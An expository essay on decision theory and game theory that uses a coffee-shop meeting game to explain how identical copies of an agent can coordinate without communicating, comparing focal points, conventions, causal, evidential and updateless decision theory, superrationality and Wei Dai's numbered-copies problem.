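# How copies of one agent coordinate across space without communicating

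## The two coffee shops and what makes the problem solvable

Two or more agents face the problem of coordination without communication when each must act, all gain if their actions fit together, and none can find out beforehand what the others will do. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd have this problem, and so do two drivers approaching each other on a road where nobody has settled which side to drive on. In the eighteenth century, David Hume discussed a version in which two men in a rowing boat waste their effort unless they pull in rhythm. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have worked out a fair amount about how ordinary people coordinate this way.

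In a more unusual case, the agents are copies. A copy is a second instance of the same decision procedure with the same preferences, such as a program running on a second machine or a person's exact duplicate in a science-fiction story. Copies may be in different places, see different things, and have no way to exchange messages. How they can still coordinate is a question for both decision theory, which is about how a single agent should choose, and game theory, which is about choices whose results depend on several agents. Part of the difficulty is that it isn't obvious whether two copies count as one agent or two.

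### The coffee-shop game

Two copies are in different parts of a town and want to meet. Each must walk to shop A or shop B, and neither can send a message. The outcome is worth 10 if they pick the same shop and 0 if they don't. The payoff is shared, meaning that one number measures how good the outcome is for both copies, so each cell of the table needs only one entry.

| | Second copy goes to A | Second copy goes to B |
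|---|---|---|
| First copy goes to A | 10 | 0 |
| First copy goes to B | 0 | 10 |

The coffee shops appear in the forum post *Cached correlated randomization*, which quotes the user Jessicata's summary of a game that Wichardt proposed in 2008. In that summary, two copies of Alice gain 5 if they meet, and they lose 1 if an enemy named Bob turns up at the same shop. The basic game is the same game without Bob.

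The standard tool for a table like this is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts that Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution for games. Both copies going to A is an equilibrium, because a copy that switches to B alone gets 0 instead of 10. Both going to B is an equilibrium for the same reason. So a copy advised to "play an equilibrium" still doesn't know which shop to choose. If one copy goes to A and the other to B, each has followed the advice by playing its part in one of the equilibria, but both get 0.

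The problem would mostly go away if the game had only one equilibrium. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis proved that in any finite two-person game where the players' payoffs coincide and there is only one equilibrium, at least one action is dominated, meaning that whatever the other player does, some alternative would have been better. The players can rule out that action and repeat the process until each has one action left. The coffee-shop game has no dominated actions, because each shop is the best choice if the other player goes there.

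Standard game theory doesn't settle where to meet even when one shop is better. If better coffee at A makes meeting there worth 11, both going to B is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to A alone gets 0. In *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, Colombo and Guala (2021) start from the problem that, by standard game theory, rational agents cannot coordinate even when there is a uniquely best way to do it. They propose that players should reason straight to the best outcome and ignore what the others believe. That would settle the game with the better coffee, but not the one where both meetings are worth 10.

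### How strangers manage

If the two people were strangers, each might choose a shop by tossing a private coin, a source of randomness whose result is independent of the other person's. The combinations AA, AB, BA and BB would then be equally likely, so the strangers would meet half the time. Their expected payoff (each possible payoff times its probability, added up) would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Neither could do better by being the only one to stop tossing, since both shops do equally well against a fair coin. Tossing coins is therefore a third Nash equilibrium, though a poor one.

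If one stranger goes to A with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10 × [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]. This is 8.2 if both go to A, each with probability 0.9, but only 1.8 if one goes to A and the other to B, each with probability 0.9, so favouring one shop helps only if the other stranger favours it too.

If one stranger has confidence *q* that the other will go to A, going to A is worth 10*q* and going to B is worth 10(1 − *q*), so A is the better choice when *q* is above 50 per cent. Lewis gives the same threshold for the same table with payoffs of 1, and shows that different payoffs can raise it. In one of his tables, matching on the first option is worth 3, matching on the second is worth 1, and a player who chooses the first while the other chooses the second loses 26. The first option is then the better choice only for a player who is more than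 90 per cent confident that the other will choose it too.

One stranger can try to gain this confidence by rehearsing the other's reasoning, but that reasoning includes a guess about what the first will do, which rests on a guess about the second, and so on. Lewis follows these nested rehearsals through several layers and finds that they can only pass along an expectation that already exists. If I expect you to expect me at A, I can conclude that you will go to A, and so go there myself. Without such an expectation at some layer, rehearsing gives me no reason to choose one shop over the other.

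The economist Thomas Schelling had already looked for the missing ingredient by asking people. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) reports answers from what he called an "unscientific sample". One question asked respondents where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had no instructions, no prior understanding and no way to communicate, and each knew the other was in the same position. A follow-up gave the date and asked for the hour. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and virtually everyone chose noon, though Schelling gives no total for either answer. In a question much closer to the two coffee shops, partners would win a prize if both named heads or both named tails, and 36 people chose heads while 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from those 42 would match about three times in four. With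 the coffee-shop payoffs, their expected payoff would be roughly 7.5, well above what they would get by flipping coins.

Schelling called what these people had found a focal point, an option that stands out in a way that makes each person expect the other to expect it. Prominence and uniqueness both help make an option a focal point. In one of his map puzzles, two parachutists had to find each other using a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

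Focal points depend heavily on who is looking for them. In an interview with Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling explained that he was teaching at Yale when he sent out the questionnaire and that many of the respondents were students. Most New England colleges then took only men or only women, couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. When he tried the question on later students, they almost never chose Grand Central. He said the puzzle first came to him on a drive across the country with two friends, after they lost one another in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon thinking separately about where they would meet if it happened again, and all three chose the main post office. Every city had exactly one, and any policeman could direct them to it. The three were also already collecting their mail at such post offices along the way, so I would not count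 on three strangers to make the same choice.

When nothing in the present situation stands out, people can often rely on precedent. Lewis treats precedent as one kind of salience: if two people met somewhere yesterday, by luck or by agreement, that place stands out to them today. A made-up precedent works as well as a real one. If I told you a story yesterday about people who got separated in the subway and found each other at Charles Street, and we get separated in the subway today, we may both go to Charles Street. Precedents can also be ambiguous. If I telephoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back, then when you telephone me today and the line goes dead, following precedent could mean that I call back again or that you do, as the original caller.

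When a precedent repeats and people come to rely on it, Lewis calls the result a convention. Under his first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone in a population conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem that conformity solves. Two people who must meet every week may begin by making appointments and end up just going to the usual place, which is a convention in a population of two. Lewis explains the "in" coffeehouse of a social circle the same way.

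Most philosophers after Lewis have assumed that a convention needs a group. *Convention for One* (2026), a short paper on the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's website, argues that one person can have conventions with their own past and future selves. In its example, Kate takes a pill at night if she is awake but can't remember in the morning whether she did, so she starts tipping the bottle over once she has taken it. She could just as well have let an upright bottle mean "taken". The paper responds to Marmor, who argued in 1996 that coordination problems need agents who are ignorant of each other's actions, and that people are not ignorant of their own past behaviour. Kate doesn't know what she did the night before, which is why she needs the bottle. Two copies of an agent in different places are also ignorant of each other's actions, but they can't use Kate's solution because neither can leave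 anything for the other to find.

### When the other person is a copy

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a forum post about agents who reason that others like them will choose alike, contains another version of the coffee-shop game. Two players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A player facing an exact copy can reason that whatever they do, the copy will do the same. They pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet, or for some equally arbitrary reason, and they win. Against anyone else, according to the post, their expected payoff would be only 1/2.

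Copies can coordinate using any reason for choosing a shop, even a silly one. Strangers need a reason that each is likely to think of, to expect the other to think of, and to expect the other to expect. Suppose an agent prefers shop B because an aunt once ran a café whose name began with B. This is useless as a focal point for strangers, who have never heard of the aunt, but it works every time between copies, because both have the same memory and give it the same weight. The same is true of a tie-break, a rule for choosing among options of equal value. "Take the first in the alphabet" works as well as "take the last", so long as both copies have the same rule.

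The two outcomes marked 0 in the table can't occur, because a deterministic procedure that starts from the same beliefs and the same information can't produce A in one part of town and B in another. The nested rehearsals also become unnecessary, since a copy that has made up its own mind already knows what the other has decided. But if each copy tosses a private coin, they are back to meeting half the time.

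The simple case rests on four assumptions, and each of them can fail.

1. Both copies use the same decision procedure. They turn beliefs, options and observations into a choice by the same method, down to the way they break ties.
2. They have a shared payoff. Identical preferences don't guarantee this: two copies that each want the last croissant for themselves have the same preferences, in a sense, and also a conflict. Schelling has a heads-or-tails game in which matching on heads pays one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reverses the amounts. The players in that game still want to match, but they no longer agree on which match is best.
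3. They have the same beliefs before either of them observes anything. If one copy started out convinced that shop A had closed down and the other did not, the same procedure could send them to different shops.
4. They know that all this holds, and each knows that the other knows it. Two identical agents might well match without knowing they are identical, but neither could count on it. Suppose there is a third option, staying at home, and the outcome is worth 6 if either of them does. An agent who thinks the other is a coin-tossing stranger expects 5 from going out, so it stays in. An agent who knows the other is a copy expects 10 and goes.

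### Three theories of choice

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should take account of a copy, and three of their theories matter for the coffee-shop game.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should chothe action with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the action does not cause. Walking to A doesn't cause the copy across town to walk to A, so an agent following CDT estimates the probability that the copy is at A and goes there if it is above one half, just as a stranger would. Knowing about the copy still helps somewhat, because an agent who notices that it leans towards A has evidence that the copy does too, and this strengthens the lean. But a lean towards B would strengthen itself in the same way, and an agent who puts the probability at exactly one half has no reason to favor either shop.

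Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action it would most like to learn it is taking. If a copy learns that it is walking to A, it also learns that the other copy is walking to A and that they will meet. The same holds for B, so each shop is worth 10 and the copies need a tie-break to choose between them.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov developed, uses two more terms. An observation is whatever a copy learns about its own situation before it acts, such as its location or an assigned number. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation a copy might receive; Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines it as a mapping from sense inputs to actions. If a copy may find itself north or south of the river, "A if north, B if south" is one of four possible policies. An ordinary agent revises its beliefs after an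 observation and then picks the best action according to the revised beliefs. A follower of UDT chooses the policy that is best according to its beliefs before the observation, and then takes the action that policy gives for what it observed. In most everyday problems the two methods lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour when copies see different things, and finding the best policy then requires a calculation that covers everything each copy might see.

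In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a forum user called AlephNeil boils the theory down to choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility by one's original beliefs. AlephNeil adds that the theory is for a single player and treats any other players as mechanical parts of the world, like robots. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a toy version of the theory, similarly admits that very symmetric games are the only ones in game theory that its proponents have any idea how to solve. This would be a serious limitation for two strangers with their own aims, but it is harmless for two copies with a shared payoff, because they can count as one player who acts in two places. If neither copy observes anything that the other doesn't, that player has two definite policies to compare, "go to A" and "go to B", and each is worth 10.

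## When both copies see the same thing

Suppose the two copies wake up in identical hotel rooms at opposite ends of town. Each finds a card on the desk that describes the coffee-shop game, lists shop A above shop B, and explains that the other copy has the same card. Both copies learn the same things.

Both copies run the same deterministic procedure *f* on the same observation *o*, so they choose the same shop, *f*(*o*), and either both go to A or both go to B. If *U*(*x*, *y*) is the shared payoff when one copy goes to *x* and the other to *y*, they only need to find the *x* that maximizes *U*(*x*, *x*). This saves more work as the number of copies or shops grows. Three copies choosing among five shops have 125 possible combinations, but only 5 in which they all go to the same shop.

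When both shops are worth 10, the shared tie-break sends both copies to the same shop, as long as it uses only information that both copies have. "Go to the nearer shop" could fail, because the nearer shop may be A for one copy and B for the other. A program that picks "at random" may still work, because many programs calculate their random numbers in a fixed way from a starting value, and two copies with the same starting value get the same numbers. If each copy flips a real coin in its hotel room, the two coins can land differently.

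### When one shop is better

Now suppose shop A has better coffee, so meeting there is worth 12. Meeting at B is still worth 10, and missing each other is worth 0.

An agent following UDT compares the policy "go to A", worth 12, with the policy "go to B", worth 10, and goes to A. An agent following EDT reaches the same answer, because going to A would be news of a meeting worth 12 and going to B news of one worth 10. Neither agent needs an opinion beforehand about where the other copy will go. (EDT does need the agent to give each of its own actions some chance. If a copy is already certain that it will go to B, the probability of anything "given that I go to A" is undefined.)

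An agent following CDT does need to estimate where the other copy will go. If it assigns probability *q* to the other copy being at A, going to A is worth 12*q* and going to B is worth 10(1 − *q*). The two are equal when 22*q* = 10, so A is better only if *q* is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

| Confidence that the other copy will be at A | Value of going to A | Value of going to B | CDT's advice |
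|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 | 7.0 | Go to B |
| 5/11 | 5.45 | 5.45 | Either |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.0 | Go to A |
| 90% | 10.8 | 1.0 | Go to A |

A copy that has no idea where the other will go, and so gives A a 50 per cent chance, gets this right. A copy goes wrong only if it starts out somewhat pessimistic about the other choosing A, which could happen for ordinary reasons. Suppose the copies remember always meeting at B, and A has only just bought its better coffee machine. Each now gives the other a 30 per cent chance of trying A, so each sets off for B. As each notices that it is leaning towards B, its confidence that the other will choose A drops towards zero. They meet at B and get 10. Neither has made a false prediction or could have done better by switching alone.

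The copies would have earned 12 with any starting confidence above 5/11, so a defender of CDT could blame their starting belief. But CDT takes that belief as given, and it comes true whenever both copies hold it and act on it. Under UDT, they choose A whether they start at 30 per cent or 90.

In other games, an agent's belief about what its copy will do can undermine itself. In *Ah, sh, push it!*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a game from Reed Richter's papers of the mid-1980s. Two people in separate rooms each face a button. If both push, each gets 10 euros; if only one pushes, each gets 100; and if neither pushes, each loses 1,000. Schwarz makes the two people atom-for-atom duplicates in a deterministic universe, so either both push or neither does, and they obviously ought to push. However, a duplicate following CDT who is more than about 92 per cent confident that the other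 will push should not push, in the hope of getting 100 euros. Deciding not to push then gives it evidence that the other won't push either, and so a strong reason to push.

In a 2008 comment, Richter argued that anyone who knows they will push has given up CDT as an account of rational choice. Schwarz replied that growing confidence that the other will push should make you want to hold back. He also admitted that there is something bad about CDT's final position, which is that at a confidence of about 92 per cent it doesn't matter what you do. CDT does better in the coffee-shop game, where its advice settles, though possibly on the worse shop.

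### What a private coin costs

Instead of picking a shop outright, the copies could each toss a weighted private coin and go to A with probability *p*. Their expected payoff would be

12*p*² + 10(1 − *p*)² = 22*p*² − 20*p* + 10.

This is a case of a general formula from Sasidevan and Sinha's *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015). They study games that look the same to every player and assume that equally rational players in such a game will adopt the same probabilities, though they may still end up taking different actions. They call the value of *p* with the highest expected payoff the co-action equilibrium.

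With the better coffee at A, the formula gives 10 when *p* is 0 and 12 when *p* is 1, so the co-action equilibrium is for both copies to go to A for certain. The expected payoff is lowest at *p* = 5/11, where it is 60/11, or about 5.45. Each player is indifferent between the shops at this probability, which makes it the game's third Nash equilibrium.

Even if each copy goes to A with probability 0.9, they can expect only 9.82, which is less than the 10 they would get by both going to B. A weighted coin beats always going to B only when *p*, the probability of going to A, is above 10/11. No coin can beat always going to A, because a random policy's expected score is an average of 12s, 10s and 0s, which can't exceed 12. Private coins can help in games where the copies must act differently, but here they can only separate two copies who would otherwise have met.

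Sasidevan and Sinha also claim that the co-action equilibrium is always unique, but the basic coffee-shop game is a counterexample. When meeting at either shop is worth 10, the formula becomes 20*p*² − 20*p* + 10, which reaches its maximum of 10 at both *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. Their method rules out flipping a coin, but the copies still need a tie-break between two equally good shops.

### Superrationality

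The idea of looking only at outcomes where everyone acts alike is older than UDT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter presented it as superrationality in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). The column describes a game he played with twenty friends, who got the rules by letter and answered by telephone.

Each friend had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and played that one choice against each of the other nineteen. If both friends in a pair chose C, they got $3 each, and if both chose D, they got $1 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose D got $5 and the other got nothing. Each friend would get $57 in total if everyone chose C and $19 if everyone chose D, but whatever the others chose, any single friend would earn more by choosing D.

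Hofstadter argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, all good reasoners will reach it, so either all cooperate or all defect. Cooperating is then the better answer. He compared this to a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither influences the other. Halfway through the calculation, the girl can still say that if she gets 49, the boy will too.

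If the copies are deterministic, only one of "both at A" and "both at B" can happen, but each copy still has to choose. It doesn't know which one will happen until it has finished thinking, just as the girl doesn't know her answer until she has done the division. The copy arrives at A by comparing 12 with 10. If it skipped the comparison because the result was already fixed, it might well go to B.

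Hofstadter was disappointed when fourteen of his friends chose D, earning $43 each, and only six chose C, earning $15 each. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to his argument. One didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, and another tossed a coin. Scott Buresh came closer to treating the others as copies. He assumed he was typical, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then held that number fixed and chose D, much as a copy following CDT uses its own leanings to predict the other and then treats the prediction as settled. The twenty friends were evidently not alike enough for Hofstadter's argument to work on them, but this isn't evidence that his argument fails for exact copies.

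He also described how a small doubt can grow in a group of similar people. In a game invented by his friend Bob Wolf, twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles. Anyone who pushes a button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who held back with nothing. Holding back is worth more than $100 on average only if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all nineteen others hold back. If each of them independently has even a 12 per cent chance of pushing, the chance that they all hold back is below 10 per cent. A player who wavers slightly can infer that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". The copies who drift to shop B out of habit have a milder form of it. Copies who compare whole policies never start wavering, because the comparison doesn't include a guess about the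 other copy.

Later writers defined superrationality formally. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) defines a Hofstadter equilibrium as an outcome in which all players choose the same action and no other such outcome pays more. In one of its examples, a version of the coffee-shop game, two players get 1 each if they both pick sushi, 2 each if they both pick pizza, and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, but superrational players pick pizza.

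Fourny relates this to a weaker assumption from the game theorists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, under which the other player's choice may vary with one's own in some unknown way. A player can then reject an option only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. In the coffee-shop game, a player can't reject anything this way, because the best result at B is 10 and the worst at A is 0. So a copy has to know that the two choices will match, not just that the other's choice may depend on its own.

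Superrationality also has trouble with ties. *Superrational types* (2018) calls an action superrationally justifiable if it gives the highest payoff assuming all players choose alike. If both shops are worth 10, both choices qualify. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gets a unique equilibrium by assuming that the game has no ties. Hofstadter's original argument doesn't settle ties either, because it only covers answers that can be determined by reasoning, and there is no reason to choose A over B when they are equally good. Two superrational strangers would both go to the shop with the better coffee, but if the shops were equally good, they would lack the shared tie-break that exact copies have.

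### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Decision theorists usually argue about copies using a harsher game. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. They know that they reason in the same way. Each can cooperate or defect, for the following amounts, with the agent's money first:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
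|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

Each twin wants money only for herself. Under CDT, each twin defects because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, so both leave with $1,000. An agent who follows EDT, or who chooses a single policy for both twins, compares the $1 million she gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 she gets if both defect, and cooperates.

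This is a worse result for CDT than any in the coffee-shop game. There, an agent following CDT will go to A if she is confident enough that the other copy will be there. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she defects even if she is certain that her twin will cooperate, because she still gains $1,000 by defecting.

The difference comes from the twins' selfishness. Suppose each cared about the total money the two received. Cooperating would then raise the total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the other twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the other twin defects. The gain is $999,000 either way, so CDT now recommends cooperating, whether the other player is a twin or a stranger. When copies share a payoff, an agent following CDT never has a reason to turn down the best outcome if it expects the other copy to do its part. The copies can still miss that outcome, as they do when both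 expect to meet at B.

### What one copy does to the other

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a symmetrical, deterministic universe in which a man comes face to face with his own double. Whenever the man throws a stone, the double throws one too. The man doesn't cause the second throw, since his hand never touches the second stone. But he can make certain that it happens by throwing his own, which Leslie calls "quasi-causing" it. The double quasi-causes the man's throws in the same way.

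Leslie then rejects the argument that defecting is better whatever the other player does. He asks the reader to suppose that pressing a button caused a replica to press the matching one. Nobody would then reason about what is best "whatever the replica does", because what the replica does would depend on the button they pressed. Leslie argues that quasi-causation guarantees the match just as well, so the reasoning fails there too. If he is right, a copy that chooses A need not worry about finding itself alone there, because its own choice rules that out.

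Yudkowsky and Soares also think the twins should cooperate, but they don't describe one twin as acting on the other. Under their functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results everywhere the function is used. On this view, the twins make a single choice that is carried out in two places. Similarly, two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 without either affecting the other.

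The causal theorist accepts that the copies will match but denies that this settles what to do. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, holds that it is rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". Neither partner's choice affects the other's, so a partner who defected would have been $1,000 worse off by cooperating. The same reasoning applies to a copy sitting with the other copy in shop B. If it had gone to A instead, it would have been drinking better coffee, but alone.

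The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. Lewis holds fixed where the other copy went, while his opponents hold fixed that both copies run the same procedure. They object that he counts an outcome that can't occur, with one copy at each shop. Lewis can fairly reply that whenever a deterministic agent imagines acting differently, it imagines something that couldn't have happened given the past, so impossibility alone is no reason to exclude an outcome.

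I don't think this exchange settles the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting yields more against any fixed choice by the twin. The causal theorist has much less to defend in the coffee-shop game. An adviser who held either theory would tell both copies in advance to go to A. A copy that followed the advice would have no regrets by Lewis's standard, since it would have got nothing if it alone had left A.

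To make one choice in two places, the copies need to share only the reasoning that produces the choice. Two calculators of different makes agree on a sum because they share the arithmetic, even if they share nothing else. Likewise, two agents with different memories and tastes could both go to A if each knew that the other compares 12 with 10 in the same way. If the shops were equal, the agents would also need to share a way of breaking the tie, which might depend on any detail of how they think.

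## When the copies see different things: choosing the whole policy first

The copies with identical cards always did the same thing, which worked because they wanted to match. If they need to do different things, being alike makes that harder. They then need some difference between them, such as a different number on each card, and each copy must independently arrive at the same rule for using it.

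### Wei Dai's numbered copies

In 2010, Wei Dai described a problem of this kind that had exposed a fault in his own theory. An experimenter copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each of you gets $10 if you choose different options and nothing if you choose the same one.

Many people immediately see that 1 can go with A and 2 with B. When some of Dai's readers pointed this out, he replied that the problem wasn't supposed to be hard for a person. He wanted to know whether an agent following his original version of UDT would find the answer by its own method, and it wouldn't.

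That first version is UDT1.0. A copy following it uses its number only to specify which of the shared procedure's outputs it is choosing, not to revise its beliefs about the world. S(1) is the procedure's output when given the number 1, and S(2) is its output when given the number 2. Copy 1 works out how well things would go if S(1) were A and if S(1) were B, then takes the better option. To do this, it has to assume something about how S(2) is linked to S(1).

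Suppose copy 1 thinks the two outputs, S(1) and S(2), always match. It then expects $0 whether it chooses A or B, so it breaks the tie alphabetically and chooses A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get $0, as each expected.

Now suppose copy 1 thinks the outputs always differ: if S(1) is A, then S(2) is B, and if S(1) is B, then S(2) is A. Both options are worth $10, so copy 1 uses its tie-break and takes A. Copy 2 also finds both options worth $10 and takes A. They get nothing again, although this time each expected $10.

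Dai considered only these two links, but assuming no link doesn't help either. If each copy thinks the other will choose A with probability *q* regardless of its own choice, then A is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars and B is worth 10*q*. Both copies choose A if *q* is below one half and B if it is above. At exactly one half, they use the tie-break again. Tossing private coins would be better than any of these, because the copies would differ half the time and get $5 each on average.

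### The fix

Dai called his revised version UDT1.1. A copy following it first compares complete policies without considering its own number. With two numbers and two options, there are four policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

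The last two policies are equally good, so the copies need a tie-break here too. If their rule is to take whichever comes first in the list, both settle on "A if 1, B if 2". Each copy then applies the policy to its own number, so copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

The copies still break ties in the same way, but they now do so when choosing a policy, where they need to agree. The policy then assigns them different actions. Copy 1 also no longer has to guess how S(2) depends on S(1), because each row of the table gives both. The people who saw the answer at once were doing much the same thing, since "1 goes with A and 2 goes with B" is a policy for both copies.

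UDT1.0 can also fail when the copies want to make the same choice. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the result to an agent, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. According to the article, an agent following UDT1.0 may take the $10, depending on its prior beliefs, but one following UDT1.1 always takes the $20.

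Suppose the agent sees heads and treats its choice on tails as a separate matter. If it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that it would choose $20 on tails, it will choose $10 now. If it is equally pessimistic when it sees tails, it will choose $10 then too, much as the copies following CDT ended up at the shop with the worse coffee. An agent that compares whole policies finds that "always $20" is worth $20, "always $10" is worth $10, and the two policies that mix the choices are worth nothing.

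### The general rule

The same method works for any number of possible observations. Let *w* stand for one way things might turn out, including what each copy observes, and let *P*(*w*) be its probability before either copy has observed anything. In that case, the first copy observes *o*₁(*w*) and the second observes *o*₂(*w*). If both follow the policy π, their actions are π(*o*₁(*w*)) and π(*o*₂(*w*)). With *U* as the shared payoff, the policy is worth

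*V*(π) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, π(*o*₁(*w*)), π(*o*₂(*w*))),

where the sum runs over every *w*. The copies choose the policy π* with the highest value of *V*, and a copy that observes *o* does π*(*o*).

The two copies get the same answer because the calculation of *V* doesn't use the observation *o*. Each copy uses its own observation only at the end, to look up its action.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, generalizes both versions of the theory. Each version uses what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a function that gives the probability of each possible course of events. UDT1.0 calculates these probabilities on the supposition that the agent gives output *Y* on receiving input *X*, while UDT1.1 uses the supposition that the agent follows a complete mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. McAllister points out that an agent that has found the best mapping and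 remembers it can look up its action for any input without calculating expected payoffs again.

In practice, a copy would go through these steps:

1. Set aside everything you have observed that the other copy may not have observed.
2. List the ways things could have turned out, with the probabilities you would have given them before you observed anything.
3. List the possible policies.
4. For each policy, work out the shared payoff in every case, assuming that both copies follow it, and average the payoffs using the probabilities from step 2.
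5. Pick the policy with the highest average. If several tie, use a tie-break that doesn't depend on what you observed.
6. Return to your own observation and do what the policy gives for it.

The third step can produce a very long list when there are many possible observations. Dai also claimed that the fix is straightforward only when all the agents share the same source code and preferences, as copies do.

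### North and south

In the next version of the coffee-shop game, each copy can tell which shop is closer to it. The town has a northern and a southern district, with one shop in each. Each copy is equally likely to wake up in either district, independently of the other copy, and sees only its own district. Meeting is worth 10 in total, and each copy that crosses town reduces the shared payoff by 1.

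There are four equally likely ways for the copies to wake up, and four policies. The table gives the payoff in each case.

| Policy | Both wake in the north | One in each district (two cases) | Both wake in the south | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Always south | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Nearest shop | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Farthest shop | 8 | −2 | 8 | 3 |

"Always north" guarantees a meeting. Each copy has to cross town half the time, so together they make one crossing on average, which lowers the average payoff from 10 to 9. "Always south" has the same average payoff. With "nearest shop", neither copy crosses town, but they meet only when they wake in the same district, which happens half the time. With "farthest shop", they also meet only half the time, and both cross town every time.

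"Always north" ties with "always south", and if the tie-break favours the north, both copies go there. A copy that wakes in the south then has to walk across town, even when the other copy is also in the south and they could have met there without walking. But neither can find out where the other is, and the average of 9 already includes those mornings.

This tie-break, too, can use only what both copies know. If the rule were "prefer the policy that favours the district you woke in", a copy in the north would choose "always north" and a copy in the south would choose "always south". Each policy is worth 9 if both copies follow it, but together the copies would be following "nearest shop", which is worth 5.

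An agent that updates its beliefs before comparing policies ends up in the same place. A copy that has woken in the north knows that it won't have to cross town to reach the northern shop. It still gives the other copy an even chance of being in either district, so "always north" now looks to be worth the average of 10 and 9, or 9.5, while "always south" looks to be worth the average of 8 and 9, or 8.5. It goes north. A copy that has woken in the south gets the same numbers the other way round and goes south. Both have compared whole policies and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, yet they meet only half the time. To agree, they have to use the probabilities from before they woke up. (Once they have fallen into this habit, a copy that started crossing town on its own would only make things worse.)

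UDT1.0 uses the earlier probabilities, but it can still go wrong here, depending on what a copy supposes about its counterpart in the other district. Take a copy that wakes in the south:

- It may suppose that it would choose the same shop by name if it woke in the north. Going north is then worth 9 and so is going south, and the shared tie-break sends everyone to the same shop. The copies get 9.
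- It may suppose that it would make the same kind of choice in the north, staying if it stays here and crossing if it crosses here. Staying is then worth 5 and crossing is worth 3, so it stays. A copy in the north also stays, and they get 5.
- It may suppose that a copy in the north would just stay there. Crossing is then worth 9 and staying is worth 5, so it crosses. But a copy in the north makes the matching assumption about the south and crosses too. They follow the worst policy of the four and get 3, like two people on a pavement who both step aside in the same direction.

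UDT1.0 doesn't specify which of these suppositions is right. A copy using UDT1.1 doesn't need to make any of them, because each policy it considers already includes an action for the other district.

Updating first and acting afterwards works well enough for most people most of the time. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* explains why. A player who acts several times and remembers everything can update as the game goes on and still find the best plan by working backwards from the last move, provided nobody else in the game can see the player's strategy in advance. The method fails for a forgetful player. Two copies that wake in different districts are in a similar position, because neither has access to what the other has seen.

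### How far back to go

For coordinating copies, "before the observation" can mean the last state they shared, which is often the moment of copying. The copies don't have to go back to a point before the agent had learned anything.

Suppose the agent was copied at noon, when it already knew where both shops were and what a crossing costs. Both copies remember this, and each knows that the other does, so they can assume it when they compare policies. They have to set aside what each learned separately after noon, including which district it woke in. This applies even to memories that no longer feel new, because Dai counts an agent's whole memory as part of its input.

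Something learned after noon can also be common to both copies. If both hear a town-wide siren, and each knows that the other must have heard it, they can plan on that basis. If the siren may have reached only one of them, the policy has to include it as a possible observation, specifying what a copy does if it hears the siren and if it doesn't.

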